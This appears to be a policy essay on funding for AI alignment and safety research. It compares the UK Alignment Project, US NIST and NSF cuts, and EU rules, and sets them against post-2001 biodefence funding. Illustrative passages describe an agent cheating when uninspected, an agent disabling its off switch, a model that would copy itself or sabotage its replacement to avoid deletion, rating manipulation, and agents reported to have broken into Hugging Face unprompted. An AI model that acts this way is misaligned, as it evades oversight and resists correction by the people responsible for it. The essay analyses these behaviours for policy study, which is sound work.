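The fund, called the Alignment Project, started with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About a fifth of that, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, so the total overstates what the British government spent. The announcement doesn't give the government's own share.

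Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than 8% succeeded. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and an even split would have given each project £450,000. The subjects include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so a government institute with "security" in its name funded theoretical research.

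Applicants had to address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. These questions are close to the usual definitions of AI control and alignment. The wording in The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* makes the size of the harm the test of a security risk, regardless of who, if anyone, intended it. Of the seven expert advisers who explain on The Alignment Project's website why the work matters, only the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser mentions attackers.

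The institute has another fund that is much closer to what a funder interested only in security against adversaries would want. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme on topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, with grants of up to £200,000. The alignment fund is more than five times that size, and its largest grants are five times as large.

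The £15 million Alignment Project was also large by the standards of the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. British support for this research didn't depend entirely on the institute, since the government's research agency ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, had already announced its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI.

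It is unclear whether the fund will have a second round. In February 2026 the institute promised to open applications for one that summer. By August, The Alignment Project was telling researchers that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million two months later. That money could pay for a second round, but the announcement does not commit the institute to one.

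### Would an adversary-only funder have paid?

The first of the three projects is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it judges claims without pursuing aims of its own. This ought to make it less likely to deceive anyone.

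A funder who cared only about adversaries would pay for the first part, because a record of each claim's source would help defend against propaganda from hostile states and false information that attackers plant for models to learn from. The funder would probably leave out the low-agency checker, which mainly protects against the model itself.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead the second project. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested people still produce a good result. For instance, an employer who can't watch a worker all day can choose a form of pay that makes honest work worthwhile. Bergemann and Morris want to apply such tools to AI systems, including control over what the system remembers, which an employer doesn't have over a worker.

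A simple example shows why memory might matter. Suppose an agent gains 10 points each day that it cheats without being caught and loses 100 if an inspector catches it. Inspections always happen on Fridays. An agent that remembers this will cheat from Monday to Thursday. If it can't remember the schedule or tell what day it is, it faces a one-in-five chance of inspection every day, and the expected result of cheating is:

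0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

An agent that cares about its points will now behave all week, even though the developer does no extra inspections. The trick fails if the agent can work out the day from other clues, such as the dates in its emails.

The project fails the adversary test because it has very little to do with spies. An agent that forgets confidential files would give a hijacker less to steal, but a rule that deletes the files after each job would do that more easily.

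The third does too. It is by the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, and it is about optimisers. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling over hilly ground, where height represents error. With an ordinary optimiser, the ball loses energy and settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein helped develop Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and continues moving. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict how likely it is to be in a given valley when training stops.

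For alignment, the valleys could be different lessons a model might learn from the same training. A customer service model could score well by learning to solve people's problems or by learning to talk them into giving high ratings. If each training run had a 30% chance of producing a model that solves problems, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one, though the developer would still need a way to recognise it. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to examine whether they can steer training towards the better solution.

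An army might fund this as assurance, but a funder worried only about adversaries would spend the money on detecting poisoned data or guarding model weights.

The institute picked these three examples to show its range, so we can't infer from them what share of the 60 would fail. Some of the others may well be useful against attackers. But both of the fund's questions are about what an AI system might do by itself, so most projects that answer them well would probably need a justification other than defending against attackers.

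### Why the American result was different

The US testing centre went through a similar change of name with about an eighth of the money.

| | UK institute | US testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60 million (about $80 million), before the October 2026 increase | $10 million |
| Loss of control | A research priority with its own teams | Joint guidance on incidents |
| Tests of uninstructed misbehaviour | Published, including tests for sabotage | No public programme for American models |
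| Alignment grants | 60 projects, with outside partners | Partner in AI Forge, which listed no active projects in late August |

Budget size alone explains some of the difference. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, is more than the American centre is allocated in three years. The centre could easily spend its whole budget on hacking and biology and have nothing left for alignment.

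**The wording of the mandates** explains only part of the difference between the British and American approaches. The American mandate doesn't exclude loss of control, and the centre later helped write guidance on it. Kyle's warning about risks from the models themselves gave British staff something extra to cite, but it didn't require them to set up an alignment fund.

**The staff** are a better explanation for the choice of research. The institute published its agenda three months after the renaming and launched the fund two months later, which suggests that its researchers already knew largely what they wanted. They also had time to carry it out. The Alignment Project reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, already one of its leaders, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the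 Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The American centre, by contrast, lost two directors between April and July.

But staff can't approve £240 million for themselves. **Ministers** of both main parties supported the institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour renamed it and kept it going. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, went further. On 30 November he called for international agreement on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

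Burnham's views can't explain a fund that started a year before he took office. They may explain part of the £120 million, but the institute's staff were also helping to form the views of the ministers who paid them. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the prime minister reads to MPs from a letter the institute had just sent him. In it, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it called this highly uncertain. It also told him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

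Britain's lack of large domestic developers may also have mattered. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no national lead in frontier models to protect, so it has less to lose than the White House. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, hours after Trump promised to resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

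Yet most countries without a company like OpenAI have no alignment fund either. Canada and Australia joined the British one. Having no such company at home is also a weakness for the institute, which has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on the goodwill of foreign developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warned that this access had come under threat. This dependence may make alignment research more attractive to the institute, since OpenAI and Anthropic want the results and are willing to help pay for them.

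The evidence suggests that alignment research survived at the institute because of both ministers and staff. Ministers provided a large, stable budget and accepted a broad meaning of "security", and experienced staff used that freedom to work on alignment. It is hard to say whether ministerial support or the staff mattered more, because Britain had both and the American centre had neither for long. If this explanation is right, the British result depends on particular people and budgets, and a future minister could reverse it without renaming the institute again.

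### The European Union's approach

The EU came to address loss of control through product regulation. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, list the code among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control and include obligations for developers.

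Under the relevant chapter, "Safety and Security", developers of very capable models have to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, along with risks from cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the justification can't be military need or the threat of enemy attack.

This gives companies a reason to pay for propensity evaluations and AI control. American companies get such a reason only from voluntary promises and, in some states, from state law. The obligations do less for basic research, because a developer can meet them with existing tests and safeguards. It has no particular reason to fund an economist's research on what an AI system should be allowed to remember. The British fund paid for that research, but the institute can't make any company use the findings.

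## Research that security budgets do not pay for

The closest American equivalent of the British alignment fund was a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on safe machine learning. It stopped taking applications a year before President Trump returned to office, so his security policy can't explain its end. Other research did lose money or official standing after his return, especially work on fairness, which tries to keep AI systems from treating some groups worse than others. Research on the theory of agents, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare was already receiving little government money.

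### The NIST agreement of March 2025

In early March 2025, NIST sent a new version of its research agreement to the consortium of more than 280 organisations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, says the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The new version also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

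Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the earlier version had encouraged members to look for discrimination by gender, race, age or economic position. The article describes the change as an order to remove the three terms from researchers' objectives, a stronger claim than WIRED made. It may also have relied on WIRED's story, so it is weak independent confirmation.

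The new wording cancelled no grants, because under this type of agreement a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with its partners but can't pay them. WIRED wrote that it was unclear whether most researchers would work any differently. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit in the consortium, said that rewriting the plan "was necessary to continue to exist". If she was right, the institute dropped the word "safety" partly to protect its work. Its tests of hacking and weapons skills did survive.

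Fairness research did worse. In May 2026 NIST took "Safety" out of the consortium's name and set up six task groups within the consortium. The only group with "bias" in its title works with IARPA, the intelligence research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The group's goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST doesn't mention discrimination in its description.

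This suggests the best security argument for fairness research. A model that misreads a dialect might miss a threat, or send investigators after an innocent person while a guilty one gets away. An intelligence agency would pay to fix that. But the argument doesn't help someone whose bank uses a biased model to refuse loans, because no adversary gains from the refusal. The British institute also left bias to others, although its original aim in 2023 had included "social harms like bias and misinformation" (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*).

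### The grants NSF cancelled

On 18 April 2025 NSF issued a statement of priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't fit it, though AI remained a priority. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) names diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects, and says the agency will not consider appeals.

The NSF's first cuts covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By 21 May, the total was 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* shows that nearly two-thirds of that money came from the education directorate.

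The number of AI safety or fairness grants among them is unknown. COSSA breaks them down by directorate, and a fairness project could belong to computing, education or social science. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* identifies some individual cases, none of them alignment research: a computer scientist's research on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, a project on AI literacy, and projects to help people detect deepfakes.

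The cuts didn't follow the adversary test either. NSF also cancelled projects on election security and on protecting computer-controlled machinery, along with grants connected to CyberCorps, a scholarship scheme for future government cybersecurity staff. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for studying and combating internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. He wondered whether officials had searched for certain words, but NSF denied having a list of words to avoid. A funder who cared only about hostile people and states would probably have kept most of this work, so the cuts are better evidence of a dispute over diversity and speech than of a turn towards security.

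In October 2025, Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) counted 417 NSF grants as "possibly reinstated" after appeals, settlements or court orders. But in September a judge had refused to block the cancellation of more than 1,600 others, according to *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (Lakhani, 2025). NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 and cancelled more grants in May, according to Grant Witness (2026). Scott (2026) calculated in *NSF grant data update* that the grants still cancelled that June had $762 million unspent when NSF first disrupted them.

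Fairness research could still get NSF funding if it had a medical purpose. In August 2025, Michigan State University began a $1 million project on fair and private healthcare models. The project's title includes "fair", but its summary in NSF's *SCH* mostly refers to "robustness across patient populations". A University of Delaware researcher received $600,000 to make language models in medicine more reliable and fair. According to UDaily's *Building trust in medical AI*, his team will have clinicians write rules such as "do no harm" and train a model to follow them. This is values training, which NSF is funding because hospitals need reliable software.

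NSF withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a project on making software more inclusive. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that some researchers changed research direction so they could keep supporting their students and publishing.

When fairness researchers lost individual grants in 2025, the NSF programme that might have replaced that funding had already lapsed. It had been NSF's main programme on fairness in AI, and Amazon helped to pay for it. NSF invited proposals in 2019, and the last call closed in August 2021. Executive Gov reported awards of up to $9.5 million in 2022.

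### The safe-learning programme

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme on machine learning in settings where mistakes are dangerous, such as hospitals and self-driving cars. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal.

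NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) was close to the reverse of the adversary test, because it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NSF sought research on preventing prediction errors and crashes, but also less obvious failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a cleaning robot might hide dirt under a carpet. NSF also welcomed interpretability research.

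NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for learning safely in unfamiliar conditions. Two were closer to what alignment researchers usually study. A Harvard team wanted mathematical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois hoped to align AI with human values by checking and enforcing limits on what it generates.

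NSF let its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme expire. The second and last proposal deadline was in January 2024, and the programme's archived page lists no successor. Projects could last up to four years, and one that tests its methods on small self-driving cars runs until July 2027, according to an NSF award record.

AI Forge is the closest to a replacement, but its projects are much shorter, and it also covers defence against attackers, which the old programme excluded. A team that wanted three years to study accidental failures would have to look elsewhere or apply several times.

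### The mathematical theory of agents

Theorists of agency study systems that choose actions to reach goals. One problem they work on is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off.

Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. It can disable the switch but loses one point for doing so. Leaving the switch alone earns it 0.8 × 100 = 80 points on average and disabling it earns it 99, so the agent disables it.

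The designers could give the agent *c* points whenever someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × *c*

This is more than 99 if *c* is above 95. But if *c* is above 100, the agent does better by being switched off than by working, and might misbehave to make someone switch it off. The designers therefore have to choose a value between 95 and 100. If the agent then discovers that the task is worth 200 points, the safe range moves to between 195 and 200, and an agent with the old compensation will disable the switch. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's estimates, perhaps even after the agent has built a successor. Theorists would like to know when that is possible.

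This work has a respectable security argument. A hijacked agent that resists being switched off is more useful to an attacker, and a proof that covers every possible input also covers the inputs an attacker would choose. However, a defender can stop most hijacked agents more easily by cancelling their passwords or cutting the power, which works regardless of the agent's goals. If a thief has the weights, the theory may not help at all, because the thief can retrain the agent and remove the compensation. The work matters most for an agent that can defeat an external switch and still has its original goals. That case involves no adversary, so the agenda fails the test.

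Governments have paid for some theory: NSF helped fund the Harvard project, and the British alignment fund supports mathematics and learning theory. In the United States, theorists of agency are more exposed to general cuts to mathematics funding than to any decision about AI safety. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half and its mathematics funding by more than 70%, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). Congress kept the total nearly flat, at $8.75 billion, but mathematics programmes still lost more than $14 million in grants that NSF had already promised.

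The same essay blames the trouble partly on the idea that nobody needs to pay human mathematicians if machines can do mathematics. AI systems can now prove very hard theorems, so theorists may get more results from each dollar, but much of the work in this field is choosing what to prove. For example, a proof that an agent doesn't mind being switched off wouldn't show that this is the right property to want, since such an agent might also do nothing to repair a broken switch. A grant for computing time doesn't pay anyone to think about which properties are worth proving.

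### Cooperation between AI systems

Researchers on cooperative AI study how systems acting for different people, companies or countries can avoid results that are bad for all of them. The best security argument for this research is about a crisis between two states.

Suppose each state has an AI agent that can launch a cyberattack. If neither attacks, neither loses anything. If only one attacks, it loses 10 points through the cost and the diplomatic damage, and its victim loses 50. If both attack, each loses 30. An agent that thinks the other will attack with probability *p* can compare its expected losses:

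Waiting: 50*p*

Attacking: 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*

Attacking looks better once *p* is above one third, so two agents that both prefer peace could start a conflict because each fears the other. Research on cooperation might lower *p*, for example by giving each agent a way to prove what its instructions are.

A funder who worries about hostile states should take this seriously, since a war that nobody wanted could do more damage than most spies. But better backups and defences could provide much of the same protection. If they cut the loss from being attacked first from 50 points to 30, the expected loss from waiting is 30*p*, which is less than 10 + 20*p* unless an attack is certain. They would also help against a state that does intend to attack. The funder would probably buy these defences first and pay only for a narrow line of research on preventing escalation.

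Most of the field has no such connection to war. If the agents of ten delivery companies all send their vans down the same empty road, the road jams and every van is late, though nobody has attacked anything. DARPA's challenge on groups of agents deals with an attacker subverting one agent, so it leaves out the case where all the agents work as intended and the result is still bad.

Assurance does little to support research on cooperation between AI agents, because a company wants good terms for its own agent and may be happy if the other side gets bad ones. Cooperation benefits everyone, which is a good reason for a civilian science agency or a charity to fund the research.

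### The welfare of AI systems

Research on AI welfare examines whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if they do. The subject is very far from a security agency's usual work, but there are two security arguments for it.

One security argument for research on model welfare is that a system with interests of its own might resist people who ignore them. If a model expects its developer to delete it, it has a reason to copy itself or sabotage its replacement. The developer might be safer if it could offer the model something it wanted, such as a promise to keep its weights. But this argument treats the model as the adversary, which the test excludes. It also concerns only behaviour, so a developer could deal with the danger by training the model not to resist. A security funder would have no reason to worry about a model that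 suffered but did its work perfectly, even though that would be the worst case for someone who cares about its welfare.

The other argument is about manipulation. A criminal or a foreign government could build a chatbot that begs people not to switch it off, then use their sympathy to get money or secrets. A security funder would pay for research on protecting people from this. But the trick works just as well if the chatbot feels nothing, so the funder doesn't need to find out whether it has feelings.

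Assurance budgets don't cover model welfare research either, since an army or a hospital wants a system that works. The remaining funders are mainly donors and the developers themselves. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. Developers have the best access to the models, but they have a conflict of interest. If their researchers concluded that a model had interests worth protecting, the company might have to change how it trained the model or limit how customers used it.

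### Who pays instead

The sums from other sources are small next to the £240 million that Britain planned for its institute over four years.

| Source | Examples from 2025 and 2026 | What recipients depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $12 million from Open Philanthropy for technical alignment and oversight in the year to July 2025, by Transformer's estimate | The priorities of one large donor |
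| AI companies | £5.6 million from OpenAI for the British alignment fund | Developers' goodwill, and often their models |
| Science agencies | $1.6 million from NSF for the two medical projects | National priorities and the yearly budget |
| Professional societies | $1 million in emergency grants from the American Mathematical Society | Money meant to last only until other funding returns |

A donor can decide quickly and can support a subject that no minister would defend in public. Donors can also bring in public money, as Open Philanthropy did with the safe-learning programme. But a field with one main donor can lose most of its funding if that donor loses interest, and its researchers have a reason to choose questions the donor already likes.

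Company funding, by contrast, creates conflicts of interest. Amazon sells AI systems that fairness researchers might criticise, and OpenAI has an interest in which alignment problems people consider urgent. A government partner can reduce the conflict by choosing the projects itself, but it can do little if a company stops paying.

University budgets suit theory better than experiments, because a theorist mostly needs time and a salary. Median research spending at American computing departments that award doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). But the growth was uneven, and the share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. If each proposal succeeded independently at those rates, a researcher who submitted four would have a 57% chance of at least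 one grant, down from 70%.

The same report warns that researchers may increasingly believe they must fit a few prominent national priorities to get funding. AI is one of those priorities, which helps theorists who mention it in their proposals. But a reviewer choosing between a better defence against hackers and a proof about a hypothetical agent's off switch will find the defence easier to justify to Congress.

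## Does a security justification change the research?

If Congress finds it easier to fund defence against hackers than theory, alignment researchers have an obvious reason to describe their work as security research. They and their critics disagree about what effects the label has beyond funding. Political scientists have studied this question as "securitisation", and American microbiologists faced it in practice after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

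### Securitisation theory

According to this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, such as their country. Governments can then take measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. The persuasion can work whether or not the danger is real.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to 25 texts from American government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. In their account, people who talk about threats name an enemy and ask for urgent, exceptional action, while people who talk about risks describe conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and ask for monitoring, regulation and safety margins. Loss of control fits the language of risks much more naturally.

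The two researchers labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. Militarisation made up 10.67% of the labels in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, but only 1.60% in President Joe Biden's executive order of 2023. Regulation made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Official bodies can evidently describe the same technology in very different terms, but these counts are weak evidence of what either body would fund.

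### What supporters hope to gain

The argument about money assumes that governments pay more readily for their own protection than for other people's. *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* applies this to AIDS, suggesting that governments that saw the disease as a security threat might find self-interested reasons to help the developing countries where most patients lived. *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* replies that self-interest also affects who gets the help, because states could put their elites and armed forces first. It concludes that the theory can't settle the dilemma, but that people who know the dangers can reduce them.

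The premise that governments fund only security against adversaries seems right, but a security mandate doesn't always bring much funding. The US testing centre had one and still got only $10 million a year.

Supporters also hope for access to secrets, such as what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. But the policy writer Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that once the important facts are secret, officials can dismiss outside experts as not knowing what the systems can really do.

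The third hope is for support from both parties. Leicht suspects that some safety advocates chose the security frame because Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might want a strategic one to be reliable. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, offers some support for this, since a Democrat and a Republican sponsored it. But the FRONTIER Act also has a sponsor from each party, and it would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. According to Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, its supporters argue that AI governance shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A bill can therefore attract sponsors from both parties without putting a security agency in charge, though two sponsors are far from a majority.

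### What critics fear

One fear is that the security label narrows the questions researchers ask. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) accepted the British institute's new name and advised Americans not to waste time debating it, but objected to covering only misuse. It compared this to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the plane. The argument was good, but it misjudged the British institute, which kept working on loss of control. The fear fits the American centre better, because it has no public programme on misbehaviour by domestic models.

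Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of national security turns choices with several reasonable answers into questions of survival. A research agenda is also a set of such choices, and an official who is thinking about survival may have little patience for slow basic research.

Critics also expect the security label to lead researchers to keep results secret, and the halt to American public reports supports this. But some secrecy may come from fear of AI itself. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. A researcher who thinks a model could kill everyone has at least as much reason to keep it secret as a spy agency does, so dropping the security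 label wouldn't necessarily make research more open.

The argument about China has two premises: naming a rival makes officials think of AI as a race, and countries in a race test less and find it harder to reach agreements. There is good evidence for the first premise. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that describing AI as a national contest makes a dangerous contest more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who blamed past failures to deal with threats to humanity on great powers that put national security first.

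Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of this, and warn that in an extreme case one country might attack another's data centres to stop it from getting too far ahead. But they also give the best reply, which is that a country that guards model weights against China also keeps them from criminals, and a country that makes its developers block help with biological weapons protects its neighbours too. States gave up their own biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons. On this view, the effect depends mainly on which threat officials have in mind and what they do about it. A researcher who warns about terrorists leaves much more room for cooperation with China, which has the same problem, than one who warns that China will win.

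The last objection is about military customers. When Britain renamed its institute, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could get systems approved before they were ready. AI Now goes further in the summary of its report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), saying that an unsubstantiated arms-race story and speculation about existential risk are helping to justify a faster rollout of military AI, often contrary to the safety standards that governed nuclear systems. Many alignment researchers would dislike this conclusion because it implies that their own warnings about extinction are part of the problem.

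They could reply that armies will buy AI anyway, and that it is better if someone competent tests it. That is reasonable as long as the tester is free to fail the product, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a company can face serious consequences for refusing the Pentagon. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) also describes the two communities clashing over how to control AI and who decides whether it is safe.

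### Keeping the programme and keeping the research

The claim that the security label keeps a programme alive needs different evidence from the claim that the programme still does the same research afterwards, but people often conflate the two.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The label keeps the programme alive | Its budget and staff hold up while similar programmes without the label lose theirs | It closes anyway, or similar programmes do just as well without the label |
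| The programme does the same research | The old questions get as much money as before, and outsiders can still read the answers | Money moves to other questions, specialists leave, or unwelcome findings stay unpublished |

Alignment research did well at the British institute after the renaming, but nobody knows how it would have done under the old name.

Budgets can also mislead, so one has to look at the amount a line of research receives as well as its share. Suppose a programme spends £6 million of its £10 million budget on research into misbehaviour that nobody instructed. After it adopts a security label, its budget doubles to £20 million, but that research receives £5 million, a sixth less than before. If the research had received £8 million instead, its share would still have fallen, from 60% to 40%, but it would have had a third more to spend.

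### US biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American addresses and killed five people. Congress and the White House responded with a huge increase in research on germs that terrorists might use. Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives its budget in millions of dollars:

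| Fiscal year | Biodefence | Other research |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |

Biodefence funding grew about fiftyfold in five years. In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists protested in the journal *Science* that the NIH director was diverting money from research that mattered more for public health. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues), they counted 33 grants on likely bioweapon agents from 1996 to 2000 and 497 since 2001. Over the same periods, grants on model microbes, which biologists use to learn how cells work, fell from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457.

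NIAID replied that the biodefence money was new. If the institute hadn't received it, NIAID said, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have, and the other research would have gained nothing. It also criticized the signatories' count of grants, which compared five years with four years and four months and covered only four review panels. By 2004, 30 panels were reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology.

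The complaint about time is right but explains only part of the fall. Scaling 52 months up to 60 raises the 289 grants to about 333, which reduces the drop for model microbes from 41% to 32%. The same adjustment reduces the drop for other disease-causing microbes from 27% to 16%. The complaint about panels is more serious, because a grant that moved to another panel would look as if it had disappeared. NIAID showed that its total number of grants in bacterial physiology had risen, but that total combined model microbes with bioweapon agents, so NIAID didn't fully answer the letter.

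NIAID's budget figures support its main point. Non-biodefence research fell from 98% of the budget to 61%, but it received 52% more money in 2005 than in 2000. NIH's spending outside biodefence rose by 50% over the same period, so non-biodefence research at NIAID kept pace with the rest of the agency. Researchers in these fields could still have felt poorer. Money for their projects rose by 40%, but the number of grants rose by less than 4% because each grant cost more. The number of grants had also fallen by 6% since its peak in 2003.

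Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists employed by NIH soon complained about its priorities too, but avoided blaming biodefence. This may mean that basic science had other problems, or that NIH's own employees had to be more tactful.

Some of the research changed little except in name. Before 2003, general microbiology funds paid for much of the work on anthrax and plague. Biodefence funds then took over paying for it, which left more general money for research on other germs. NIAID's biodefence list also included tuberculosis, influenza and Salmonella, which people catch naturally. Spending on tuberculosis research rose by 105% between 2000 and 2004. *Biodefense Research* (Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2008) adds that studies of anthrax had taught biologists about the human immune system and suggested new treatments for cancer.

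Later evidence was mixed. Elizabeth Casman's team studied publications on anthrax and Ebola and found that both fields grew after 2002, with more papers and authors. But authors also left sooner, and the research became much less efficient. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported that the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3. The team linked the decline to two security laws that restricted access to dangerous germs. Papers per dollar is a crude measure, since money spent on a vaccine factory may produce no papers, but a fall this large is still worrying.

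The products were disappointing too. BioCentury's *Biodefense report card* found that a decade and more than $20 billion had produced a few new medical countermeasures, but nothing for most of the germs on the government's threat lists. The country did have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone.

The expansion may have increased the danger. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence scientist had posted the anthrax. By 2008, Richard Ebright, the microbiologist who had organised the open letter, estimated that about 15,000 people had access to live bioweapon agents, at least 20 times as many as before, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*.

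### Where the comparison with AI fails

Biodefence funding supports the claim that a security justification can bring in money without cutting the total for everything else. American alignment researchers have less reason to expect the same result, because NIAID's 2005 biodefence budget was about 166 times the US testing centre's annual allocation, and a new priority is much more likely to displace an old one when there is little new money.

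AI security and alignment research also overlap less than biodefense and public health research do. A tuberculosis drug works whether the infection was deliberate or natural, but a backdoor detector may miss a goal that nobody planted. Some AI control measures do work against both thieves and escaping models.

On the other hand, alignment researchers don't need a foreign attack to get attention. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being told to. Companies already pay for much of the research on such behaviour, so alignment researchers depend far less on government funding than microbiologists did on NIH.

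Casman's finding about efficiency probably applies best to alignment research. If interpretability researchers have to work inside an isolated enclave where every program needs approval, they may learn less per dollar even with more funding.

### Candour towards funders

Suppose a researcher who thinks loss of control is the main danger from AI applies for a grant to look for backdoors in Chinese models. She isn't being dishonest if she believes the search is useful and intends to do it well. The funder is paying for the work, and she doesn't owe the funder a full account of her motives.

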